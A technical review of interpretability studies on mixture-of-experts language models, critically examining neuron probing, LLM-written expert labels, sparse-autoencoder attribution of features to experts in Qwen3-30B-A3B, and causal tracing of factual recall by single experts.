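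The 58 concepts are 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX (a language for typesetting formulas), 20 elements of computer code and 10 properties of a token's characters, such as whether it contains a digit. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of it. In mixture-of-experts models, they trained a separate probe for each expert, using only the tokens that the router had sent to it. They trained each probe on three quarters of its tokens and tested it on the rest.

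Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the fraction of tokens marked by the probe that have the property) and recall (the fraction of tokens with the property that the probe marks):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

For each concept they reported the best layer of each model and, in mixture-of-experts models, the best expert.

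The gap between experts and dense models was largest with a single neuron ($k=1$), where the best experts often had nearly perfect scores and dense models did much worse. Mixtral, which selects a quarter of its experts, beat the dense models but scored noticeably lower than models with sparser routing, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects about 6 percent.

To check whether the total number of parameters could explain the difference, they compared OLMoE with the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many parameters per token. OLMoE still did better, and they consider this strong evidence that sparse routing is the main cause. But the two models were trained on different text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of routing.

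A high score at $k=1$ also doesn't show that the neuron is monosemantic, since it may respond to other things too. For example, one neuron could score well on three of the concepts, "numeral", "contains a digit" and "all digits". A direct test of monosemanticity would start from a neuron and check everything that activates it.

### The best of 6,144 experts

The table lists the six mixture-of-experts models from the densest routing to the sparsest. The last column is the number of layers times the number of routed experts per layer, so it is slightly too high for any model with some dense layers.

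| Model | Shared experts | Routed experts (selected) | Routing sparsity | Neurons per expert | Routed experts in the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8×7B | 0 | 8 (2) | 25% | 14,336 | 256 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0 | 32 (4) | 12.5% | 2,880 | 768 |
| OLMoE | 0 | 64 (8) | 12.5% | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 2 | 64 (6) | 9.4% | 1,536 | 1,792 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 1 | 64 (4) | 6.3% | 1,536 | 3,008 |
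| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0 | 128 (8) | 6.3% | 768 | 6,144 |

The models with sparser routing also have more experts, and the best of many scores tends to be high by luck alone. Suppose every probe had a true accuracy of about 80 percent. A dense model with 36 layers has 36 candidates, each tested on 1,250 tokens, and the best would appear to be about 82 percent accurate. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an expert that received an even share of the 5,000 tokens would have only about 78 for testing. The best of 6,144 probes tested on that many tokens would appear to be about 95 percent accurate.

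This calculation uses accuracy instead of F1 and treats the probes as independent, which real probes are not, so it probably overstates the bias. But the bias would produce the same trend Herbst and colleagues report. Choosing the best expert on one set of tokens and scoring it on another would remove the bias, but they do not describe doing this.

Filtering the tokens by expert may create a second advantage. Half of the original tokens have the property, but the fraction can be very different among the tokens routed to a particular expert. If 90 percent of an expert's tokens are LaTeX superscripts, a probe that marks every token as a superscript has an F1 score of 0.95 without using the neurons at all. On balanced data, the same probe would score 0.67. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter, but they don't mention rebalancing the classes afterwards.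 If they didn't, some of the scores reflect how the router sorted the tokens, not information in the neurons.

A control could give dense models the same advantages by clustering the inputs to a dense layer into 128 groups, training a separate probe on each group, and keeping the best probe. If the gap at $k=1$ remained, that would be much better evidence that experts have cleaner neurons.

### Labels for whole experts

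If an expert's neurons are fairly clean and the router sends it only related tokens, the whole expert might have a role that a person could describe. To find such roles, Herbst and colleagues ran two million tokens through each model in passages of 32 tokens. For each expert, they collected the 40 passages with the highest peaks in its contribution norm. They gave 20 of these to Gemini 3 Flash Preview, marking the expert's tokens and listing the three next tokens that the expert's output most favored at each peak. Gemini then wrote a label of 3 to 12 words for the expert.

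To score the label, the researchers gave the same language model, in a separate step, 10 passages from the expert's top 40 and 10 on which other experts in the layer were active. The model judged whether the marked tokens in each passage fit the label. They labeled the experts in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 1,090 experts in all. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, compared with 0.67 for a scorer that accepted every passage, and those for Qwen3 were often above 0.9.

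The scores show that most labels describe an expert's strongest activity well, but the 40 passages are only 0.06 percent of the text, so the scores don't measure how well the labels describe the rest of the expert's activity. If an expert responds to about 11 clusters of meaning, as *RouterInterp* found in a late layer of OLMoE, an accurate label for one cluster would leave out the others.

Labels based on passages chosen by contribution norm may also miss an expert's most important effects. The chosen passages are those where the expert's output is largest, but *From Observation to Intervention* found that the size of the output is a poor guide to whether the model's prediction depends on it.

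Many of the labels are also vague. In layer 4 of ERNIE, 22 of the 64 begin with a phrase like "Mid-word tokens" or "Sub-word segments", and most of these go on to mention proper nouns or technical terms. Labels like these would do little to explain why a model gave a particular answer.

Even a label with a high score can misdescribe what the expert does. The label for expert 60 in layer 9 of OLMoE, which scored 0.88, refers to proper names and places from non-Western cultures. When Herbst and colleagues examined this expert more closely, they concluded that it detects recurring letter patterns inside names and transliterated words, responding to spelling more than to meaning. One of its top passages, for example, is about the website GuruFocus.com.

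Conversely, a low score can mean that the language model wrote a poor label for an expert whose role is easy to describe. Expert 10 in OLMoE's last layer promotes verbs after words like "to" and "can", but its label restricted this to verbs of achievement and overcoming. The scorer therefore accepted only one of ten genuine passages, and the F1 score was 0.18.

Herbst and colleagues report that labels are more reliable in models with sparser routing and cite ERNIE as a denser model with somewhat lower scores. But ERNIE's routing is sparser than OLMoE's, and three models from different developers are too few to establish a trend.

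### The missing shared experts

ERNIE's labels cover the 64 routed experts in each layer, numbered 0 to 63. Its two shared experts have no labels. GLM-4.7-Flash also has a shared expert, but Herbst and colleagues did not label any of that model's experts. They list both models' shared experts without saying whether they probed them, so the probing results may also cover only routed experts.

Probing ERNIE's shared experts could provide a control that comparisons between models lack. A shared expert processes every token, as a dense network does, but it has the same training data as the routed experts. If neurons become cleaner because an expert receives only some of the text, the routed experts should have cleaner neurons than the shared ones in the same layer. The test would have to use the same tokens for both kinds of expert and account for the larger number of routed experts.

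Labeling a shared expert would require a different scoring method, because the scorer relies on which tokens the expert processed, and a shared expert processes all of them. One solution would be to mark only the tokens where the expert's contribution has a large norm.

### Triggers and targets

Herbst and colleagues tested whether experts affect predictions in the way their labels suggest, using 10 random experts from each of three layers of OLMoE. A language model used each label to write 20 short texts. Each text had a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word that it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". The researchers checked the texts by hand, then ranked the experts in the layer by their direct logit attribution to the target.

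In most cases the labeled expert ranked first or among the top eight. In 80 percent of cases, the router did not select it for control texts written for other experts in the same layer. Herbst and colleagues took this as confirmation that their labels capture how the model works.

The results are weaker than they appear, because OLMoE selects only 8 of its 64 experts for each token. The other 56 contribute nothing, so any selected expert that raises the target's score at all is among the top eight. On average, an expert is also absent from 87.5 percent of tokens, so being absent from 80 percent of the control texts doesn't show that an expert is selective.

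More usefully, the router consistently selected the expert on the matching texts, which would happen 12.5 percent of the time by chance. This supports the labels as descriptions of when an expert runs. The evidence for what the expert causes is weaker, because direct logit attribution misses any effect through later layers, and one of the three layers was layer 4 of 16. Removing the expert and measuring the target's probability would be a better test.

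### Narrow tasks or narrow subjects

Researchers have disagreed about whether experts specialize in broad subjects, such as biology, or in particular kinds of token. Herbst and colleagues conclude that both views are incomplete and that experts perform narrow tasks. Their clearest example, expert 17 in OLMoE's last layer, promotes the brackets that close LaTeX expressions, and its label had a perfect F1 score.

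They also measured specialization without labels. They grouped the model's vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens, using between 10 and 5,000 clusters, and compared the clusters each expert received or promoted with the average for its layer. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The table shows the results for the LaTeX expert and for expert 59 in layer 14, which completes terms from role-playing games.

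| Expert | Tokens received, 10 clusters | Tokens received, 5,000 clusters | Tokens promoted, 10 clusters | Tokens promoted, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |

In OLMoE's late layers, scores for promoted tokens were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues interpret this as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects.

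But dividing clusters into smaller ones can never lower this score, and it usually raises it. Suppose a layer promotes four groups of tokens equally often and one expert promotes only the first group. The expert's score is 0.55. If we merge the four groups into two, the score falls to 0.31, although the expert has not changed. The clusters in the study were not exact subdivisions of one another, but we would still expect the score of almost any specialized expert to rise with the number of clusters.

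Both experts receive tokens of many kinds and promote a narrow set, but one closes brackets and the other supplies the vocabulary of a subject. The scores therefore can't distinguish a narrow task from a narrow subject. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), which builds its labels from sparse autoencoder latents, describes separate experts for Java and for web interfaces, so some experts do seem to specialize in narrow subjects.

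### What splitting experts leaves unchanged

Even if sparser routing makes experts easier to label, this would not show that fine-grained segmentation does, because segmentation doesn't change the fraction of experts that are active ($mK/mN=K/N$). *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of how to configure mixture-of-experts models, defines expert size separately from the ratio of total to active parameters.

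In a summary for the machine learning conference ICML, Herbst and colleagues wrote that the effect becomes cleaner the fewer modules a model uses at once. Their results concern the fraction of experts selected, not the number. Mixtral selects the fewest experts of the six models, but it scored lower than models with sparser routing. Taken literally, the summary would imply that segmentation is harmful, because segmentation increases the number of experts selected.

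Expert size could also explain part of the trend. Mixtral has the widest experts and Qwen3-30B-A3B the narrowest, and they are at opposite ends of the sparsity range. Comparing GLM-4.7-Flash with Qwen3-30B-A3B would help separate size from sparsity, because both select the same fraction of their routed experts. GLM selects 4 of 64, with 1,536 neurons each, and Qwen selects 8 of 128, with 768 neurons each. Segmenting GLM's routed experts with $m=2$ would produce exactly Qwen's numbers. Herbst and colleagues do not discuss this pair, and the comparison would still be imperfect because the models come from different companies and only GLM has a shared expert.

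Better evidence would come from models that have the same data, training method and parameter counts and differ only in $m$. Researchers could probe their neurons and label their experts, using the same number of candidates for each model.

### Superposition in a toy model

A small artificial experiment does come close to varying only $m$. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, trained networks to compress a list of 100 numbers and then reconstruct it. Each number stands for one feature, or concept, and is usually zero. An expert with $d$ hidden dimensions and weight matrix $W$ computes

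$$\hat{x}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. With fewer dimensions than features, the network must either leave out some features or store them in overlapping directions. The second choice is superposition, and it causes interference, because an active feature also slightly activates others.

The dense network had 20 hidden dimensions. The three mixtures divided the same total among 4 experts with 5 dimensions each, 10 with 2, and 20 with 1, and selected 1, 2 and 5 experts respectively. The dense network had the most features per dimension, and this number fell as the number of experts rose. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that more experts mean less superposition.

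The ratio of active to total experts hardly changes in this experiment, although the paper presents the study as evidence about that ratio. The ratio is 25 percent with 4 experts, 20 percent with 10 and 25 percent again with 20. Going from 4 experts to 20 is an exact case of segmentation with $m=5$. If superposition really fell, the size of the experts had an effect that routing sparsity can't explain.

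The formula they used may account for some of the decline, however. For $E$ experts with $k$ selected, it is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{d},$$

where $\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared weights, approximates the number of features in expert $e$. They describe $p_e$ both as the probability that expert $e$ is used and as its average gate value after rescaling. Selection probabilities add up to $k$, which the factor $1/k$ cancels. Rescaled gate values add up to one, so in that case the factor shrinks the result. If every expert stored two features per dimension, the measure would be 2 for the model that selects one expert, but 0.4 for the model that selects five.

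The mixtures had less superposition, but they reconstructed their input less well than the dense network at every level of feature sparsity. The gap narrowed as they gained experts. Storing features in overlapping directions lets the dense network keep more of them.

Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean less superposition, so their result does not imply that each neuron has a single meaning. Two features can be at right angles, and so not interfere, while both involve the same two neurons. A probe with $k=1$ could then miss them. The toy models also have no attention and receive independent artificial features, and the researchers say they are uncertain whether the findings apply to language models.

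### Language models that differ in the size of their experts

The closest comparison on real text appears to be an Amazon experiment in *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026). It trained small single-layer models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts. The basic model selects 4 of 32 experts. Of two finer versions, one splits each expert in half and the other into quarters, with the same total and active parameter counts as the basic model.

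Falke and colleagues measured specialization by routing purity, the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over all experts. They excluded tokens common to many languages, such as digits and punctuation. Among models with finer experts, the ones with the lowest loss had higher purity and used their experts less evenly. The researchers infer that using experts evenly matters less when the experts are smaller.

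This is modest evidence that smaller experts can specialize more. But each version included many runs with different methods and strengths of load balancing, and the finding is about where the best runs fell, so it doesn't isolate the effect of expert size. Routing purity also measures only which tokens an expert receives, so an expert that processes only Thai could still have neurons that each respond to several unrelated concepts.

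*FineRMoE* (2026) reports that experts resemble one another less in finer-grained designs. But the experts in its coarse model started as identical copies of one trained network, which could explain much of the difference.

Neuron activity within an expert can also change while the number and size of the experts stay the same. In a layer that selects 2 of 8 experts, *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) reduced the number of active neurons from about 313 to 166 by changing how the router chooses experts. A comparison of expert sizes would therefore need to measure sparsity within experts too.

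Researchers have already trained suitable series of models for other purposes. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) compares models that select 4 of 64, 8 of 128, 16 of 256 and 32 of 512 experts, with total and active parameters approximately fixed. The loss was lowest with 256 experts in the smaller models and with 128 in the larger ones, and the other versions were at most about 1 percent worse. Probing and labeling the experts in such a series would test the effect of segmentation directly, and the small differences in overall quality would do little to confound the result.

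## Qwen3-30B-A3B: dividing each feature among the experts that produced it

In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues measured how much each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B contributes to individual features of a layer's output, which labels for whole experts, like those Herbst and colleagues collected, do not show. The model has 128 routed experts per layer, selects 8 for each token and has no shared expert. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of three layers, then divided each latent's activation among the experts that produced it.

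The division is exact arithmetic and doesn't approximate later layers. But it covers only what experts write into one layer's output, as represented by one trained autoencoder. Testing whether the model's answers depend on the experts with the largest shares requires an intervention, which another 2026 study performed in a version of the same model.

### From a layer's output to shares

An autoencoder of this kind has an encoder, which converts the layer's output into latent activations, and a decoder, which rebuilds the output from them. For the layer's output $y$, without the residual, Zhuo and colleagues compute

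$$f=\mathrm{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}\,y+b_{\text{enc}}\bigr),\qquad \hat y=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The TopK step keeps the 100 highest values, provided they are positive, and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices to bring $\hat y$ close to $y$. The dictionary has 1,048,576 latents for an output of 2,048 numbers, so very specific patterns can have their own latents. Zhuo and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for layers 4, 30 and 46, each on about 3.2 billion tokens, and computed their statistics on another 1.5 billion.

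Before the TopK step, the encoder is affine, which means that it only multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. An active latent $i$ therefore has the value $w_i\cdot y+b_i$, where $w_i$ is its row of the encoder matrix and $b_i$ its bias. The layer's output is itself a weighted sum, $y=\sum_{j\in\mathcal{T}}g_jE_j(u)$. Substituting this sum gives

$$f_i=b_i+\sum_{j\in\mathcal{T}}a_{ij},\qquad a_{ij}=g_j\,w_i\cdot E_j(u).$$

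A latent's activation is a bias plus one term for each selected expert. This resembles direct logit attribution, with the latent's encoder row in place of a next token's direction. Because the encoder takes the layer's output directly as input, there is no normalization or later layer to approximate.

Suppose a layer selects experts A and B for a token, and their terms for some latent are 0.6 and 0.2. Expert A's share is then 75 percent and expert B's is 25 percent. Zhuo and colleagues leave the bias out of these shares and count negative terms as zero.

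They then average over a large body of text. If $T_i$ is the set of tokens on which latent $i$ is active, their definition of the contribution fraction reduces to

$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{t\in T_i}\frac{\max(0,a_{ij}(t))}{\sum_k \max(0,a_{ik}(t))},$$

where an expert that the router did not select counts as zero. An expert dominates a latent if its contribution fraction is at least 0.2. Since the fractions for a latent sum to one, no more than five experts can dominate it.

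### How concentrated the contributions are

Every term includes a gate value, but the shares are much more concentrated than gate values alone would make them. Zhuo and colleagues ranked the eight gate values at each token and the eight shares for each active latent. At layer 30, the largest gate value averaged 0.231 and the largest share averaged 0.512, while the smallest gate value averaged 0.074 and the smallest share averaged 0.005. Layers 4 and 46 show the same pattern.

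Some of this difference would arise even if no expert had a lasting preference for any latent. If all eight gate values were 0.125 and the experts' terms varied at random, following an exponential distribution, the largest share would still average 0.34, because sorting the shares puts whichever expert contributed most in first place. Repeating the measurement with random directions in place of the latents would show how much of the 0.512 comes from sorting.

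The contribution fraction is better evidence of lasting preferences, since it follows the same expert over many tokens. The table gives the results for the three layers. Overlap is the Jaccard similarity between the sets of latents that two experts dominate. The last row gives the fraction of the variance in the layer's output that the autoencoder did not reproduce.

| | Layer 4 | Layer 30 | Layer 46 |
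|---|---|---|---|
| Latents with no dominant expert | 7.0% | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| Latents with exactly one | 57.4% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
| Latents with one or two | 89.9% | 85.1% | 92.7% |
| Median overlap between two experts | 0.00011 | 0.00010 | 0.00014 |
| Largest overlap between two experts | 0.138 | 0.098 | 0.317 |
| Variance not reproduced | 12.6% | 25.1% | 7.6% |

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that one or two experts usually account for a latent's activation, but a threshold of 0.2 is low for that claim. An expert with a contribution fraction of 0.21 can be a latent's only dominant expert while other experts supply 79 percent of the positive contributions. Counts at a threshold of 0.5 would show how many latents have one expert as their main source.

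The counts also give a latent active on a few thousand tokens the same weight as one active on millions. If common features come from many experts and rare ones from a single expert, the percentages would overstate how concentrated the layer's output is overall. The average share of 0.512 avoids this problem because it counts every activation.

The overlap between experts is low partly because most latents have one dominant expert and there are 128 experts to choose from. At layer 30, spreading the jointly dominated latents evenly over all pairs of experts would give an overlap of about 0.002. The actual median is about a twentieth of that, because a tenth of the pairs account for 78.5 percent of the overlap. The experts in these pairs tend to do related work. In 19 of the 20 pairs with the largest overlap, both experts belong to the same broad subject or function, compared with 12.8 percent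 of all pairs.

### Experts for Java and for web pages

Zhuo and colleagues used GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, to describe up to 2,000 of each expert's dominant latents at layer 30. For each latent, the model received the five passages with the strongest activations, five chosen at random from the rest, and the next tokens that the latent promotes or suppresses. The random passages make the descriptions depend less on a latent's strongest activations.

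Expert 50 mainly drives latents for Java, such as "Java import statements" and "JDBC generated keys". Expert 57 drives latents for front-end web development, including HTML, CSS and JavaScript. When GPT-5.5 judged the latents' descriptions separately, it assigned 86.7 percent of expert 50's to Java development and 78.6 percent of expert 57's to front-end development. For latents from the other experts, it assigned 1.9 percent to Java development and 3.5 percent to front-end development.

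This is good evidence that some experts have a narrow subject. But Zhuo and colleagues chose the themes after reading the descriptions, and they report these percentages for only four of the 128 experts. The other two of these four specialize in geometry (78.1 percent) and in arithmetic and polynomials (59.1 percent).

Several labels join subjects with no obvious connection. Expert 72 is labeled "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", expert 111 "Python competitive programming and Star Wars", and expert 3 "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics". Experts like these are polysemantic even if each latent they drive has a single meaning.

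*RouterInterp* offers an explanation for such combinations. Subjects that rarely occur together can use the same expert with little interference, since the expert seldom has to process both at once. Load balancing could have a similar effect if it makes the router spread one subject's tokens over many experts. *RouterInterp* counted about 11 clusters of meaning per expert in OLMoE and nearly the same number in gpt-oss-20b. An expert with one coherent subject would have a single cluster, and random assignment would produce about 16.6.

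The two studies disagree less than it appears from these numbers. *RouterInterp* assigns each latent to at most one expert and sorts the descriptions into about 50 clusters, so two Java latents about databases and phone apps might count as different meanings, whereas Zhuo and colleagues ask whether both concern Java. *RouterInterp* also examines what makes the router select an expert, while the contribution fraction is based on the expert's output after selection.

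Expert 72 shows the difference between the tokens an expert receives and what it writes. Weighted by gate value, the most prominent tokens routed to it are function words such as "the" and "and", which reveal little about its role. But one of the latents it drives is active only at the "<=" sign in the loop condition of a binary search. The latent captures both the sign and its context, whereas a count of routed tokens would record only the sign.

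### What the shares leave out

An expert that suppresses a feature has no share in it, because negative terms count as zero. Suppose the two experts from the earlier example contribute 0.6 and 0.2, a third contributes −0.4 and the bias is −0.3. The latent's activation is 0.1, and the first two experts' shares are still 75 and 25 percent. The third expert has no share, but removing its output would raise the activation to 0.5.

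Zhuo and colleagues drop negative terms because latents that an expert suppresses completely never appear among the active ones, so averages of negative terms would miss the strongest suppression. At layer 30, an average of 1.29 of the eight selected experts had no positive term for an active latent, compared with 2.09 at layer 4 and 1.64 at layer 46. The shares therefore cover most of the selected experts, but measure only their support for features.

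The bias causes a different problem, because it can make an expert's share differ from the fraction of the activation lost when its output is removed. Without the third expert, the activation in the example is $0.6+0.2-0.3=0.5$. Removing A's output while keeping B's gate value the same lowers the sum to −0.1, so the latent becomes inactive. Removing B's output instead leaves an activation of 0.3. The activation therefore falls by 100 percent without A and by 40 percent without B, although their shares are 75 and 25 percent.

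The bias also makes the exact division less unique than it appears. Qwen3's gate values sum to one, so the bias can be moved inside the sum:

$$f_i=\sum_{j\in\mathcal{T}}g_j\bigl(w_i\cdot E_j(u)+b_i\bigr).$$

If A and B both have a gate value of 0.5, each takes half of the bias. Their terms become 0.45 and 0.05, and their shares become 90 and 10 percent. Both divisions add up exactly to the same activation. Leaving the bias out is reasonable, since it belongs to the autoencoder and not to any expert, but that is a choice about how to report the result.

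### How much depends on the autoencoder

All the labels come from layer 30, where the autoencoder missed a quarter of the variance in the output. The shares don't show which experts produced the missing part. Zhuo and colleagues also acknowledge that an autoencoder can split one feature among several latents or absorb one feature into another. If it splits Java into thousands of latents and a common grammatical pattern into only a few, Java will add far more to the counts than the pattern will.

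Another training run might produce a different dictionary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested this for transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a layer's output from its input. Of about a million transcoder features for a dense model, only 22,000 had a close match in a second training run, and these accounted for 13.7 percent of activations. About half of the matching features closely followed a single neuron of the original network, and that half produced roughly three quarters of the matching features' activations.

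This figure may not apply to the latents in Qwen3, because transcoders and autoencoders have different training objectives, but it is a reason to do a second run. An expert's role could well be more stable than its latents, because two dictionaries might split Java into different latents and still attribute most of it to expert 50.

Latents may also have so few sources because some of them match single neurons. Each neuron in a mixture-of-experts layer belongs to one expert, so if a latent reproduces a neuron's output direction, that neuron's expert will tend to receive a large share of the latent, whether or not its other neurons do related work. In a layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that 15.8 percent of a transcoder's features closely followed single neurons. Zhuo and colleagues did not compare their latents with neurons, so it is unclear how much this contributes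 to their results. The theme percentages are still informative, because an expert made of unrelated neurons would not have latents that mostly concern Java.

### Restoring one expert's output in a damaged run

Even a stable division would show only what the experts add to the layer's output, and the rest of the model might make little use of it. Zhuo and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for later work, that removing an expert mainly affects the latents it dominates. Within the same layer, this follows largely from the formula, since removing the expert subtracts its terms. The decomposition can't show whether the model would then write worse Java, which is the more important question. Gate values, after all, vary with the size of an expert's contribution but barely predict the damage from removing that expert.

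In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested how single experts affect factual recall. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the version of the model before it was trained as an assistant. A typical prompt is "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", with "Virginia" as the correct answer and "Milan" as the wrong one. They measured the difference between the two answers' logits, $\Delta=\ell(\text{true})-\ell(\text{false})$.

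The experiment damages the model's recall and then repairs part of it:

1. Run the original prompt and record what the experts write at its last token.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject, here the name of the road. This lowers $\Delta$.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but replace one layer's expert output at the last token with the output from the original run. The resulting rise in $\Delta$ is called the rescue.
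4. Do the same for a single expert by adding the difference between its weighted outputs in the two runs, $\delta_e=c_e(\text{original})-c_e(\text{noisy})$. An expert that the router did not select contributes zero.

Lu and colleagues used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, then tested both on another 128. They chose layer 44 and, within it, expert 69, which had the highest average rescue among experts that ran on at least half of the first set of facts. On the new facts, restoring the whole layer's expert output raised $\Delta$ by 0.901. Restoring expert 69 alone raised it by 0.463, or 51.4 percent as much.

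The controls are stronger than those in most studies of single experts. Across the 116 new facts on which expert 69 ran, its average rescue was 0.513, compared with 0.054 for the expert in the same layer with the most similar gate value. When both changes were rescaled to the same length, the averages were 0.239 and 0.051. The length of the change therefore explains more than half, but not all, of expert 69's advantage. Using the change recorded for a different fact lowered $\Delta$ by 0.032, so the effect depends on the expert's output for that particular fact.

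Restoration nevertheless reversed only a small part of the loss. The noise lowered $\Delta$ by 5.70 on average; restoring layer 44 recovered about 16 percent of that, and restoring expert 69 about 8 percent. The correct answer became more probable for 67.2 percent of the facts but never became the model's top prediction. Expert 69 had the largest effect of the selected experts in 53 of the 115 cases where a ranking was possible, which is fewer than half.

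Expert 69 also probably doesn't store just one kind of fact. It ran on 116 of the 128 facts, which concerned countries, employers, languages and other relations. Its average rescue was 1.24 for the administrative region of a place and only 0.02 for the genre of a work. It may help turn information from earlier layers into an answer, particularly when the answer is a place. Lu and colleagues restored outputs only at the last token and kept the routing fixed, and they caution that this doesn't show where the model stores a fact.

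The intervention supports the general idea that one routed expert can supply much of a layer's useful effect. It doesn't confirm the feature shares of Zhuo and colleagues, who examined different layers and apparently a later version of the model. Expert 69 of layer 30, which they label "JavaScript web and Swift iOS programming", is also a different network from expert 69 of layer 44. The largest share at layer 30 averaged 51.2 percent, which is close to expert 69's 51.4 percent of the rescue only by coincidence, since the first figure covers whichever expert contributes most to each latent and the second follows one expert across facts.

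Researchers could connect the two methods by training an autoencoder on layer 44 of the base model. They could then find the latents that expert 69 drives, restore only those parts of its output, and measure how much of the rescue remains.

Lu and colleagues also tested Mixtral, which selects 2 of 8 large experts per layer. The expert they chose had less effect than other selected experts, but the pair of selected experts did better than random pairs from the same layer by 0.303. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's finer division into experts may allow narrower roles, but note that the models also differ in training, architecture and the facts tested. The comparison is therefore consistent with a benefit from smaller experts, but it doesn't separate that benefit from the effects of these other differences.

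### Adding a shared expert to the formula

The decomposition extends easily to models with shared experts, although Zhuo and colleagues do not make this extension. If the shared expert has no gate, as in *SPRI* (2026), a method for converting dense models into mixtures of experts, and the autoencoder learns from the layer's complete output, a latent's activation is

$$f_i=b_i+\underbrace{w_i\cdot E^{\text{shared}}(u)}_{\text{shared term}}+\sum_{j\in\mathcal{T}}g_j\,w_i\cdot E_j(u).$$

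If a model has several shared experts, each has its own term. If a shared expert has a gate, as in Qwen1.5-MoE, its term includes the gate's value.

In the earlier example, the routed experts contributed 0.6 and 0.2. If the layer also has a shared expert whose term is 1.2, the positive terms total 2.0.

| Source | Term | Share of routed terms only | Share of all terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared expert | 1.2 | – | 60% |
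| Routed expert A | 0.6 | 75% | 30% |
| Routed expert B | 0.2 | 25% | 10% |

A still contributes three times as much as B. But if these shares were typical of the latent, B would fall below the 0.2 threshold and the shared expert would become the main source. An analysis that omitted the shared term would rank the routed experts correctly but greatly overstate their contribution to the feature.

A shared expert could also dominate many latents partly because it runs on every token where the latent is active, which raises its average share. If the router selected A on only half of those tokens, and A's share was 30 percent each time, A's contribution fraction would be 15 percent.

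The shares are further complicated if part of the shared expert's output is constant. Suppose 1.0 of its 1.2 is the same for every token. Moving that 1.0 into the latent's bias leaves every activation unchanged but reduces the shared term to 0.2. The shares become 20 percent for the shared expert, 60 for A and 20 for B. Subtracting each shared expert's average term over a large body of text would separate its constant contribution from its response to particular tokens. Reporting the shares with and without this subtraction would show how much it changes them.

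### The closest measurement in a model with a shared expert

No published study appears to have measured these shares for autoencoder latents in a model with shared experts. The closest results come from Shabalin and Piotrowski's preliminary analysis of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a Google model with one shared expert and 128 routed experts per layer. The router selects 8 of the routed experts. Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs for 23 short prompts. Each graph links the neurons active on a prompt and estimates how much each one influences the predicted token, both directly and through later neurons.

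In most layers, the routed experts together rarely accounted for more than half of the influence. In the last five layers, removing the least influential neurons from the graphs left no routed neurons. Within the routed part, one or two experts usually had most of the influence. The Gini coefficient averaged 0.92, compared with 0.62 when Shabalin and Piotrowski spread each neuron's influence evenly over the eight selected experts. So the shared contribution can be large even when the routed one is highly concentrated, as in the made-up example.

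The significance of a one-half share depends on the shared expert's width. If it were the same size as each of the eight selected experts, it would supply a ninth of the neurons that run on a token, so half of the influence would be 4.5 times its proportional share. If it were as wide as all eight combined, half would be proportional.

Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the low routed influence may reflect a problem with how attribution graphs work. Removing weak neurons could also understate the routed experts' influence if it is spread over many small contributions. The graphs use neurons instead of latents and estimate effects on the final prediction instead of contributions to one layer's output, so the figure of one half can't be used in the extended formula.

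In a handful of graphs from two Qwen models, Shabalin and Piotrowski noticed that important neurons in the shared expert mostly responded to several unrelated concepts. In many layers, one routed expert stood out, and its neurons had similar themes. If a systematic study confirmed this pattern, the shared term in the formula would often be large but hard to describe, while the largest routed term would be easier to label.

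## Very small experts and routes through many experts as units of attribution

Expert 111 in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B contributes to latents for both competitive programming and Star Wars, so knowing that it produced part of an output is little help in working out what that part was for. Two studies from April 2026 try to solve this problem by changing the unit of attribution in opposite directions. One uses experts with a single neuron each. The other keeps experts of ordinary size and looks for meaning in the sequence of experts that a token passes through across layers.

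### Experts with one neuron

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained models of 76 to 84 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. Each of the eight layers has 1,024 routed experts and no shared ones. Expert $i$ has one vector $d_i$ that it compares with the token's vector $h$, and another, $v_i$, that it writes:

$$E_i(h)=\mathrm{SiLU}(d_i\cdot h)\,v_i,$$

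where SiLU is another name for the Swish function. The expert always writes along the same line, and only the amount varies. This is the limit of fine-grained segmentation, where an expert and a neuron are the same thing.

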